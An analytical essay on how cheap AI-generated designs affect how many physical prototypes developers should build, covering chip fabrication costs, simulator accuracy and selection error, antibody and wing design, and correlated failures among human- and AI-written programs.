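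Design appears to cost far more than masks. IBS estimates that developing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (Tom's Hardware, *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*). Once the masks exist, the silicon is comparatively cheap. IBS expected a processed wafer to cost about $30,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*).

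The IBS totals are probably too high for most chips. In 2018 IBS estimated $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, but according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*, only two or three such chips would be in production if that were true. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* describes the IBS figures as maximum costs.

A second variant of the same chip could use most of the same software and many of the same verification tests, but it would still need its own masks, wafers and measurements. Even an accurate total for the project would therefore not give design's share of c, the cost of one more variant. AI could save hundreds of millions of dollars on a project without changing the best number of variants much.

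Developers of small chips can avoid most of the mask cost by sharing a wafer with other customers. The German research institute IHP offers space on a 130-nanometre run for €1,500 per square millimetre, falling to €1,000 if customers book enough area. Fabricating a four-square-millimetre design would cost €6,000 at the higher price, probably less than a month of an engineer's time. IHP delivers 20 bare chips after about six months. Design may well account for most of c in this case, so making it free could justify several times as many variants if better performance adds value.

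The wait is also a reason to build variants side by side. Ten variants on one run would cost €60,000 at the higher price, while trying them one after another would take about five years. More advanced chip generations have similar schedules. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists a 7-nanometre run at TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Customers had to reserve a place by 23 December 2025 and submit final designs on 5 April, with chips due on 6 August.

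However, foundries can stop offering shared runs, as TSMC did for its 130-nanometre process in early 2026. The French laboratory OMEGA uses engineering runs instead, according to its *TSMC 130 nm status* (2026).

Some AI-generated chip designs have been sent for fabrication. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which students had to generate circuits by prompting language models. The organisers submitted 11 designs together. Two came from the winning student teams, and mentors and professional engineers finalised the other nine. All 11 passed the layout checks, but this doesn't guarantee that the manufactured chips will work. The designs were separate projects rather than 11 attempts at the same circuit.

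Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* goes too far in saying that no AI-designed chip exists in physical silicon. Mirfasihi and colleagues cite an earlier project, Chip-Chat, that used conversations with a language model to produce a manufactured chip, and Google has used AI layouts in its own processors. Verkor, whose processor the article describes, planned to demonstrate its design on an FPGA first.

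An FPGA is a cheap substitute for a first manufactured chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI, Rising Chip Complexity Complicate Prototyping* (2023), Steve Roddy, an executive at the chip technology firm Quadric, said that simulation followed by an FPGA prototype was practically the only way to test a design fully before paying for masks. A team with ten promising designs could load all ten onto FPGAs and manufacture only one, although an FPGA cannot reproduce the speed or power consumption of the final chip.

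### Lithography tools and their subsystems

Cost figures are much harder to find for lithography prototypes, because ASML and its suppliers do not usually publish what each one costs. But the formulas still set limits for complete tools. Suppose success is worth $1 billion and a complete tool costs $300 million to prototype. A second prototype is worth building only if it costs no more than a quarter of the value of success, here $250 million, so the developer should build at most one. Free design could justify a second only if it cut the cost by at least $50 million, and if it cut only that much, each tool would also need about a 50% chance of working.

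The same limit applies to a new chipmaking process. TechInsights' *Cost Explorer* (2025) puts research and development for one leading-edge generation at close to $10 billion. At that price, success would have to be worth at least $40 billion to justify developing two rival processes side by side, even at the most favourable probability of success.

Developers can try far more variants if they build subsystems separately. Suppose a tool needs four new subsystems, and each version of a subsystem has a 50% chance of working. The chance that all four will work in a complete prototype is then 6%. Building three complete prototypes at $200 million each would cost $600 million and give an 18% chance that at least one works as built.

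For $240 million, the developer could instead build three versions of each subsystem, at $20 million per version, and test them separately. The chance that every subsystem has at least one working version is 59%. If assembling a tool from the working versions cost another $200 million, the total would be $440 million. A developer that built three complete tools could also reach 59% by swapping parts between them, but it would have to pay for three copies of everything else.

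This comparison makes subsystem prototypes look better than they are, because it assumes that their failures are independent and that parts which work alone will work together. ASML's scanner, for example, was not ready for the company's 1,000-watt light source. All versions of a subsystem must also fit the same space, connections and controls, which limits how different the designs can be. An AI system that could redesign the rest of the tool for each version would remove that limit, but the developer would then have to rebuild the rest of the tool too.

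For tools like these, cheap design should therefore lead to more light sources, mirrors and stages long before it leads to more complete machines.

### If AI also makes fabrication cheaper

So far, only the cost of design has fallen. AI may also lower the cost of fabrication, and this is the best argument for expecting many more prototypes. In the $20 million example, the results would be:

| What AI makes cheaper | Cost per prototype | Best number, pass/fail | Best number, Gumbel |
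|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 million | 11 | 5 |
| Design is free | $16 million | 12 | 6 |
| Design is free and fabrication costs half as much | $11 million | 13 | 9 |
| Design and fabrication are both free | $6 million | 16 | 17 |

If developers need only one success, even free fabrication raises the best number of prototypes only from 11 to 16. If better performance keeps adding value, the best number more than triples. With fabrication free, evaluation is the only remaining cost, and developers could build still more prototypes if AI reduced that cost too.

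AI could start by producing designs that are easier to make. When LEAP 71 tested its first engine, a member of the Sheffield team pointed out that some of its outlets were angled at 105 degrees. Making them 90 degrees would have halved the machining time without much effect on performance. Josefine Lissner, who runs the company, had also followed advice to make every hole 10% smaller, so the workshop had to machine all of them. A good machinist could have caught both problems in a conventional design. But once engineers put a rule to prevent such problems into design software, every later design can follow it without extra work.

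Developers can also save money by building small test pieces instead of whole subsystems. The Swiss Nanoscience Institute's *2026 price list for NFLab services for for-profit external customers* lists an electron-beam machine that writes very fine patterns at 50 Swiss francs an hour, and staff at 150 francs an hour. If a developer needed a staff member throughout, labour would make up three-quarters of the bill. An AI system that planned the work and operated the equipment could therefore save more than a cheaper machine would.

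Testing a sample part can settle only some design questions. A sample of a mirror coating can show whether the coating survives the light, but not whether the mirror stays aligned inside a vibrating machine. The Exploration Company (2026), which is developing a lunar lander engine, tested components before moving on to the complete system, then carried out 26 firings in seven weeks.

The case for automated assembly is weaker, at least for precision machines. Board manufacturers can make and assemble a new circuit board within a week because they already have standard processes and suitable machines. LEAP 71 printed its first engine in two parts, which avoided much of the usual assembly, but people still had to drill, clean and plumb it by hand. A new light source needs far more alignment than that engine, and its builders would first have to develop the automation. That may be worthwhile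 for a company that expects to build dozens of similar prototypes, but it would be expensive for one that needs only three.

### More projects rather than more variants

Cheap design can also increase the total number of prototypes by making new projects worthwhile. A first prototype that costs $20 million and has a 20% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $100 million. Free design lowers the cost to $16 million and the break-even value to $80 million. A project whose success is worth between $80 million and $100 million now justifies one prototype, but not a second.

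The effect on the total number of prototypes depends on how many projects were just below the old break-even point. Suppose the number of projects worth more than a given amount halves when that amount doubles. Free design then increases the number of worthwhile projects by 25%. Each old project gets one more prototype and each new project gets one, so the total also rises by 25%. The average stays at five prototypes per project because the new projects lower it by as much as the extra prototypes for old projects raise it.

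Free design has a larger effect if much of the design work is shared by all the variants, as it is for chips. Suppose a project needs $100 million of shared design work, plus $20 million for each prototype. It is worth starting only if success is worth at least about $300 million, and at that value the developer should build five prototypes. If AI does the shared work for free, the break-even value falls to $100 million, and many smaller projects become worthwhile. But if success is worth $300 million, the developer should still build five prototypes, because each one still costs $20 million.

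Small chips fit this pattern, with new projects coming from people who would otherwise have built nothing. Tiny Tapeout, a service that lets beginners share space on a chip, enabled more than 2,000 designs in three years, according to *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026). When 18 high-school students worked with a language-model assistant in the same system, all eight groups completed a chip design in a 90-minute session.

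Experienced engineers may use cheap design in the same way. On a personal blog, rockyco describes an automated process that generated 20 FPGA decoders for 5G signals, 19 of which matched the clock speed of a commercial product. Each decoder was for a different setting of the 5G standard, so all 20 were useful.

If more projects are started, the number of finished prototypes will probably rise too, but by less. In the student competition, 69% of the 604 participants had never used Verilog, the language in which they had to describe their circuits. The participants formed 108 teams, but only 22 teams completed all four stages, and only the two winners had their own designs sent to the factory. Mirfasihi and colleagues had no comparison group working without AI, so we cannot tell how many teams would have finished without it. They conclude that language models made it easier to start but did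 not remove the difficulty of timing, verification and physical layout.

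## Simulation and ranking before anything is built

A developer with 10,000 AI-generated designs for a subsystem would simulate them, rank them by score and build only the top few. How well this two-stage selection works depends on simulator accuracy, r, the correlation between a design's simulated score and its real performance. The ranking is perfect when r is 1 and no better than random when r is 0.

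### How much ranking can achieve

Suppose that the real quality of the designs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer generates N designs and picks the one with the highest score. Compared with an average design, its expected real quality is

r × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The top score lies m(N) standard deviations above average, but on average only a fraction r of that lead is real. The expected quality of the top-scored design, in units of σ, is:

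| Designs simulated | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 4.9 |

Improving the simulation's accuracy soon helps more than adding designs. Going from 100 designs to 10,000 improves the expected result by 54% at any value of r, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 improves it by 80%. With r at 0.5, a developer would have to simulate about 180,000 designs to match the expected result from 100 designs with r at 0.9.

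Each extra design also adds less expected value than the one before. If σ is $128 million, as in the earlier comparison of distributions, and r is 0.5, simulating one more design adds about $230,000 when the developer already has 100, but only about $1,600 when there are already 10,000. The smaller gain may not cover the cost of a simulation that runs for days.

### What the prototypes can still reveal

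Once the developer knows a design's score, there is less left to find out by building it. The standard deviation of its real quality falls from σ to

σ√(1 − r²).

With r at 0.5, 87% of the original uncertainty remains. With r at 0.9, only 44% remains, about half as much.

Under the Gumbel rule, the best number of prototypes is b/c, and b shrinks in the same proportion as the uncertainty. With b at $100 million and c at $20 million, the developer should build five prototypes without a simulator, four with one if r is 0.5, and two if r is 0.9.

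Even two may be too many, because the rule treats all the prototypes as equally promising. The runner-up among 10,000 designs scores about a quarter of a standard deviation below the winner. If quality is normally distributed and σ is $128 million, also building the runner-up adds about $55 million when r is 0.5. When r is 0.9, it adds only about $20 million, roughly the cost of building it. These figures also assume that the simulator's errors are independent, but a single flaw in a simulator can make a whole set of prototypes fail.

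The effect is similar when the developer needs only one success. In the pass/fail example, a simulator that raised each prototype's chance of success from 20% to 50% would cut the best number of prototypes to build from 11 to 5.

### When a better simulator justifies more prototypes

Better simulation has the opposite effect if none of the designs was previously worth prototyping. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 designs would meet the requirement, success is worth $1 billion and each prototype costs $20 million. The results below account for lower-ranked designs being less likely to succeed.

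| Simulator accuracy (r) | Success chance of the top-scored design | Best number to build | Chance of at least one success | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 6% | about 15 | 49% | $190 million |
| 0.5 | 32% | 9 | 91% | $730 million |
| 0.7 | 69% | 4 | 97% | $895 million |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1 | 99% | $970 million |

A developer who chose designs at random would be below the 2% break-even point and should build nothing. Even an r of 0.1 would make the first prototype worth building. The best number of prototypes to build then jumps to about 15 and falls again as the simulator improves.

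Better simulation can therefore lead to more prototypes or fewer, depending on where in the table the developer starts. Circuit-board designers, whose software can check most of the rules a board must meet, are probably near the bottom. The engineers who found that EUV light behaved very differently in practice than in theory were probably much nearer the top.

AI antibody design shows how large the change can be. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular target. Developers now generate designs in software, score them and make only the best ones in the laboratory. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), a preprint from the developer of the AI model Chai-2, reports tests of at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets. The hit rate, meaning the share of designs that bound to their target, was 16%, and half of the targets had at least one successful design. Earlier computational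 methods had hit rates more than 100 times lower, so researchers had to screen thousands or millions of designs.

Under the pass/fail formula, such an improvement can raise or lower the best number of tests. If a binder is worth 100,000 times the cost of a test, the best number falls from about 4,600 at a hit rate of 0.1% to 56 at 16%. If a binder is worth only 100 times the cost of a test, the best number rises from zero to 16 over the same range. Laboratories with cheap mass screening would therefore run far fewer tests, while those that have to make and measure each antibody separately could start work they would not have attempted before.

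The reported 16% hit rate also doesn't apply evenly to every target. If each design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs per target would have produced at least one binder for about 97% of the targets. The developer found one for only 50%, so the failures must have clustered on certain targets, and extra designs for those targets would have been less likely to bind than the 16% rate suggests.

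A second company, the drug developer Absci, reports similar numbers in *Origin-1* (Levine, King and colleagues). It tried its system on ten targets with no known structure to guide the design, tested fewer than 100 designs per target, and found usable antibodies for four. The team had to develop its own scoring method because standard protein-folding models are poor at judging antibodies attached to their targets. Both companies have an interest in good results, and an antibody that binds still needs much more work before it could become a drug.

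### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Aircraft makers have ranked designs in simulation for decades. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), software that calculates how air flows around a shape, and then test scale models of the best wings in a wind tunnel.

Boeing built and tested about 77 wings for the 767 but needed only seven for recent models such as the 787, according to Doug Ball, a chief engineer at the company, quoted in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009). Ball's *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (2008) gives 11 wings for the 787 and shows the number of computational fluid dynamics (CFD) runs rising 60-fold since the 767.

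Boeing's press releases give different numbers. Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 wing configurations for the 767 programme and expected no more than a dozen for the 7E7, the original name for the 787. Boeing (2004) said it had tested as many as 60 wing designs in wind tunnels in the past. The company may have counted variants differently, but all the figures imply that the number fell by at least three-quarters.

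Better simulation was probably the main reason. Ball also said the price of wind-tunnel testing had risen sharply over 25 years, which would have reduced the number of wings worth testing even if the software had stayed the same. Boeing's engineers had also learned from several other aircraft in the meantime.

Wind-tunnel testing fell much less than the number of wings. Ball put the reduction at about 50%, and Boeing still planned more than 15,000 tunnel hours for the 787. Kraft writes in *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* that the average number of tunnel hours per aircraft, military and commercial, kept growing for 30 years, even though the tunnels became at least four times as efficient.

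Kraft worked at a US Air Force centre that runs wind tunnels, so he had a reason to defend them, just as Boeing had a reason to advertise its software. But he agrees that simulation reduced the number of configurations engineers test. He attributes the extra hours to the computerised controls that military aircraft now rely on, which need more data about each configuration. Simulation therefore reduced the number of configurations without reducing the evaluation each one needed.

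According to Kraft, engineers discover an average of ten structural flaws when they first fly a new military aircraft, even after extensive simulation and ground tests. The worst can cost $1 billion to fix and delay a programme by a year or more. He says that major defects usually appear where large subsystems meet. An EUV machine has many of these junctions, so a developer could use simulation to choose a good light source and still need a complete prototype to learn how it behaves with the optics and the vacuum system.

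Carmakers also have a strong reason to simulate crashes. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) puts the cost of a physical prototype for a crash test at hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the test destroys the prototype. A virtual car is fairly cheap once engineers have built the model. We can't infer from these costs how many fewer real cars carmakers crash because of simulation.

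### More compounds in the drug laboratory

Drug chemists, by contrast, began making and testing more compounds at once. They used to make and test 5 to 10 at a time, according to Loch and colleagues. New methods then let them make many related compounds together and test them automatically, which cut the cost per compound by orders of magnitude. By the late 1990s, drug companies were testing hundreds or thousands of compounds in a batch.

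Boeing's engineers could predict more accurately which wings would perform well, but each tunnel model remained expensive. The drug companies' chemists could make and test each compound more cheaply, so larger batches were worthwhile even without better predictions. AI that only generates and ranks designs would leave hardware developers in Boeing's position, with expensive prototypes, unless building and testing also became cheap, as in the chemists' case.

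Larger batches did not make new drugs cheaper to develop overall. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted R&D cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. Over part of that period, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and the cost of screening a compound library fell tenfold.

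Scannell and Bosley explain the contrast with a model much like two-stage selection. Laboratory tests and animal experiments take the place of the simulator, and the real result is how a drug performs in people. The correlation between test results and performance in people corresponds to r, and they call it "predictive validity". They found that raising this correlation by 0.1 often improves decisions more than screening ten times as many compounds.

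The formula for two-stage selection gives a similar result. With 10,000 candidates and r at 0.5, a tenfold increase in candidates would raise the expected quality of the winner by 14%, while raising r to 0.6 would raise it by 20%. If r is already 0.9, however, a tenfold increase in candidates adds more than perfect accuracy would. Scannell and Bosley likewise found that volume helps a great deal when predictive validity is high and hardly at all when it is very low.

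One good test is more efficient than several weak ones. In one example, only the best tenth of compounds are good enough, and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 requires about 14 compounds for every good one found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 require 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 require 70.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that predictive validity fell over the decades because diseases with good laboratory tests got good drugs first, and researchers then moved on to diseases with worse tests. This is plausible but hard to check, since companies seldom know how well a test predicts results in patients until years later. Their calculation shows only that a modest fall in accuracy could have cancelled out the gains in volume.

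Hardware developers should at least be able to measure r sooner than drug developers. They can test within months whether a light source's power matches the prediction, whereas a drug may take many years to reach large clinical trials.

### How a search selects the simulator's errors

The design with the highest score in a large search usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the simulator overestimates it. Suppose that each simulated score equals the design's real quality plus a random error, and that both have a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between score and real quality, r, is then about 0.7. The winner among 10,000 designs will score about 5.4σ above average, but only about 2.7σ of that will be real quality.

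Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this excess the "selection tax". If the errors average zero and have a typical size e, they prove that the expected excess is at most

2e√(ln N),

and that in some cases it does grow in proportion to √(ln N). Going from 100 designs to 10,000 raises this limit by 41%. With purely random errors, the larger search still finds a better design, but the developer will be more disappointed by it.

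A flaw that favours a particular kind of design can do much more harm. In an invented example, the simulator's scores correlate with real quality at r = 0.9 for most designs, but one design in 1,000 triggers a fault that gives it a top score even though its real quality is average. With 100 designs, there is a 10% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and the winner's expected real quality is 2.0σ. With 1,000 designs, that expected quality falls to 1.1σ. With 10,000, it is close to zero because a design that triggers the fault almost always wins. The developer would do better to stop after about 150 designs.

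Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured this problem in *Sim2Real Predictivity* by running nine navigation programs on a real robot in a laboratory and in a simulation built from a 3D scan of the same room. With the simulator settings from a public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Some of the programs had learned to hit a wall and slide along it, which gave them a shortcut through space that was not really open, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall.

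Kadian and colleagues then raised the correlation to 0.844 by changing the simulator's settings. They chose the settings using the same nine programs, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for others. The candidates were control programs rather than machines, but a developer who ranked machines with a flawed simulator would face the same problem.

Choosing the top scorer in a simulator can even be worse, on average, than choosing at random. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared real robot results with scores from an existing set of simulated tasks and found a correlation of −0.475, so programs that scored higher in simulation tended to do worse on real robots. When the researchers matched the simulation to the conditions of the real tests, the correlation rose to 0.895.

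*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had conventional optimisers and AI agents search for efficient aircraft wings, entirely in software. Each wing was defined by 38 numbers. A fast model trained on earlier simulations could score a wing in about a second, while a CFD check took about 30 hours of processor time. Each search could use at most 4,096 fast scores and 32 CFD checks.

Of the 6,629 CFD checks, 4,009 returned no score. In most of these, the software could not divide the space around the wing into a usable grid of cells, and in many others the flow calculation failed or ran out of time. The same software produced a grid for 999 of 1,000 wings that had already passed an earlier simulation. The fast model was trained only on successful simulations, so it often gave high scores to the kinds of wings for which CFD tended to fail.

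Yang and colleagues also trained programs to predict which wings' calculations would fail. The programs were moderately useful on existing data, but some did no better than guessing on the designs that the optimisers proposed. When a calculation fails, the developer has no trustworthy score for that wing, which might still fly well. A search that favours such wings can therefore use up most of its budget on designs whose quality remains unknown.

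Two other teams found the same pattern in electronics. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), optimisers searched for power modules that would put little stress on a ceramic layer. The fast model underestimated the stress most for the designs it rated best, by about a quarter in the first round, though part of that gap may come from the slower simulation used to check it. *HFORD* (2026) describes tiny components for high-frequency chips that matched their targets almost perfectly in a fast model but missed them in a full electromagnetic simulation, even though the fast model had performed well on ordinary test data.

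Some errors come from what the simulation leaves out. In a study of portable bicycle pumps reported by Stanford GSB (2001), people who saw nine new concepts on a screen made nearly the same choices as people who handled physical prototypes. But one pump, the Gecko, ranked fourth among those who saw it on screen and last among those who handled it, probably because its rubber finish was poor. The virtual versions were good enough to screen most of the concepts, but a physical prototype was still needed to reveal the Gecko's weakness.

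### How prototypes correct the simulator

Engineers can use a prototype to correct the simulator if they record the prediction before the test and compare it with the measurement afterwards. If every prototype falls short of its prediction by the same amount, they can lower all the predictions by that amount, and the ranking stays the same. But if only designs with narrow cooling channels fall short, correcting the model for those channels changes the ranking, so they should run the search again.

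A constant error matters little when the aim is to choose between designs. In one case described by *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a simulator based on a video-generation model underestimated how often robots would succeed at their tasks but still predicted their relative performance well, with a correlation of 0.86 across different types of change for the strongest control program. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore favours measures that check whether the simulator ranks candidates correctly, with larger penalties for reversing two candidates whose real performance differs widely.

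Such a check can miss rare errors if the developer picks the designs at random. Suppose the simulator badly overrates one design in 1,000. A developer who tested 50 random designs would have a 95% chance of missing the problem, yet the winner of a search through 10,000 designs could easily be one of the overrated ones. Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the selection on several fresh batches of designs and testing the winner of each. They also insist that predictions may guide the search, but that the developer must never count them as measurements when deciding whether a design has succeeded.

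In a trial of 432 fast models on problems with known answers, testing the designs each model ranked highest predicted how well it would choose much more reliably than the usual measure of accuracy did. Screening with a model checked this way reduced the number of expensive evaluations 25-fold, or 14-fold for a campaign of 100 designs when the evaluations used to train and check the model are counted.

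The problems involved choosing settings and structures for machine-learning systems, so an "expensive evaluation" meant training a neural network. The standard check takes 120 rounds of tests. Developers could run that many on small samples of a mirror coating, but nobody will build 120 light sources to check a simulator.

Building only the top few designs can also make a good simulator look poor. The ten best of 10,000 designs all have similar scores, so most of the differences between them come from the simulator's errors. Even if r is 0.9 across all the designs, the correlation among those ten would be only about 0.5, and with so few tests it could easily come out near zero. The developer might then abandon a simulator that had already narrowed 10,000 designs to ten strong ones. Adding one or two prototypes with middling scores would give a better estimate of the simulator's accuracy,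 although those prototypes would have little chance of being the best.

Such prototypes can be worth their cost. In the example with 10,000 designs, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the expected gain by almost $240 million. The developer could build 11 prototypes at $20 million each just to improve the simulator, and the increase in expected gain would still exceed their cost if they raised r that much. LEAP 71 varied its rocket engines for much the same reason.

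Test results are most useful when they change which designs come next. Yang and colleagues compared optimisers that used CFD results only to choose among existing wings with ones that also used them to generate new wings. The optimisers that generated new wings from the results were more likely to end with a valid wing, although one method's wings were less efficient. AI agents with no fixed procedure did about as well as the best optimisers over 32 CFD checks, but telling agents to write reflections or plan ahead did not consistently help.

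More simulation can't replace these measurements when r is low. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a statistical method that combines many simulated robot trials with a few real ones. When the simulated and real results agreed poorly, adding simulated trials made the estimate no more precise than using the real trials alone.

Plentiful designs make better simulators more valuable, which is one way they can justify more prototypes. Raising r by 0.1 improves the expected quality of the winner by 0.25σ if the developer has 100 designs and by 0.39σ if the developer has 10,000. With σ at $128 million, those improvements are worth about $32 million and $49 million. If raising r by 0.1 required two $20 million prototypes, spending that $40 million would lose money with 100 designs but pay off with 10,000.

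## Failures that many designs share

A shared failure is a flaw that makes several designs fail because they depend on the same assumption, model, part or supplier. If a developer builds ten light sources and all ten need a mirror coating that the plasma destroys, the developer has paid for ten prototypes but had only one chance of success. The formulas for the best number of prototypes assumed that each one succeeds or fails independently. When shared failures are likely, there are fewer independent chances of success than designs.

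### What designs can have in common

Designs that look quite different on paper can still depend on the same thing:

- AI model: a model that misunderstands how tin debris spreads may repeat the mistake in every design it produces.
- Training data: models from different companies learn from much the same text, so an error in the standard textbooks can affect all of them.
- Simulator: if it underestimates heating, the designs that score best may all run too hot.
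- Specification: if it leaves out vibration from the rest of the machine, every design that meets it may still fail in use.
- Materials: a coating or seal that degrades under EUV light defeats every design that uses it.
- Supplier: a late or faulty batch of lasers stops every branch that needs them.
- Test rig: a badly calibrated power meter can reject ten good light sources or pass ten bad ones.

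Human developers have the same problem. Scherer assumed in his dartboard calculation that every throw lands independently, but he warned that a single organisation may favour certain broad approaches. Its trials then cluster, and the average payoff from a given number of trials falls. If a developer takes all its designs from one AI model and ranks them with one simulator, its trials could easily cluster even more.

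### When the designs' quality is correlated

Suppose that a design's real quality has a standard deviation of σ, and that the qualities of any two designs have a correlation of ρ. We can then split each design's quality into a common part and an individual part:

average + σ√ρ × (common part) + σ√(1 − ρ) × (individual part).

Both parts are draws from a standard normal distribution, but all the designs have the same common part. Building more prototypes and picking the best cannot improve it. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the best of n prototypes should beat an average one by

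σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n).

When the correlation between designs (ρ) is 0.75, picking the best one gains half as much as it would if the designs were independent. The best of ten correlated prototypes should be 0.77σ above average, which is less than the 0.85σ expected from the best of three independent ones. A hundred correlated designs give about the same gain as six independent ones, and a thousand give about the same gain as 12.

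Fewer prototypes are then worth building. If σ is $128 million and each prototype costs $20 million, the best number to build falls from four to two. If each costs $1 million, it falls from about 50 to about 27.

Trammell (2026) similarly argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred copies of an AI model, each as clever as Einstein, might still have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr did.

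### When every design needs the same assumption to hold

The pass/fail model needs a different correction. Let a be the chance that some shared assumption is true, for example that a coating survives the plasma. If it is false, every prototype fails. If it is true, each prototype succeeds independently with a chance of p/a, which keeps its overall success chance at p. The chance of at least one success among n prototypes is then

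a × [1 − (1 − p/a)^n].

The chance that at least one prototype succeeds can never exceed the chance that the designs have no fatal flaw in common. If that chance is 70% and each prototype has a 20% chance of success overall, ten prototypes have a 68% chance of producing a success, compared with 89% if their outcomes were independent. A thousand prototypes would raise the chance only to 70%.

The nth prototype is worth building as long as V × p × (1 − p/a)^(n − 1) is at least c. With the same invented values as before, $1 billion for a success and $20 million per prototype, the results are:

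| Chance that the shared assumption holds | Best number to build | Chance of success with the best number | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (independent) | 11 | 91% | $694 million |
| 90% | 10 | 83% | $627 million |
| 70% | 7 | 63% | $494 million |
| 50% | 5 | 46% | $361 million |
| 30% | 3 | 29% | $229 million |

Each prototype has a 20% chance of success in every row, so engineers who assessed the designs one at a time would see no difference between the rows. They would also struggle to find the problem in test results, because the correlation between any two prototypes' pass/fail results is only 0.11 in the 70% case, far too small to detect in a batch of ten. That correlation still reduces the developer's expected gain by $200 million.

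A cheap test of the shared assumption can therefore be valuable. In the 70% case, a test that settled whether the assumption was true before anyone built a prototype would be worth up to $47 million, mostly because the developer could cancel seven doomed prototypes if it were false.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers have tested whether failures are independent much more thoroughly than we could expect from builders of expensive machines. They became interested because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. If the versions' mistakes are independent, the majority will rarely be wrong.

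*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

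Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Using programmers from two universities didn't help, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

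Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

A model by Eckhardt and Lee, which was already available when Knight and Leveson published, explains how people can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. For two programs written separately, the chance that both fail on a random input is

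(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

When some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but in this example they both fail on an average of one in 10,000.

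The shared-assumption model has the same form. A prototype's failure chance is 100% if the coating doesn't survive and about 71% if it does, and this variation makes joint failures more common.

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Separate teams therefore remove less dependence when they use the same method than when they use different ones.

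### Programs and answers from AI systems

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

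The most common mistake was again in the geometry. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Some of the rarer failures came from ambiguity in the specification.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in the group made, but not those that two shared. The experiment used a single specification and one program per combination, so the exact numbers could easily change with a different task.

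AI models also choose the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models that agree on the right answer would then both be marked wrong.

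*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But on 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

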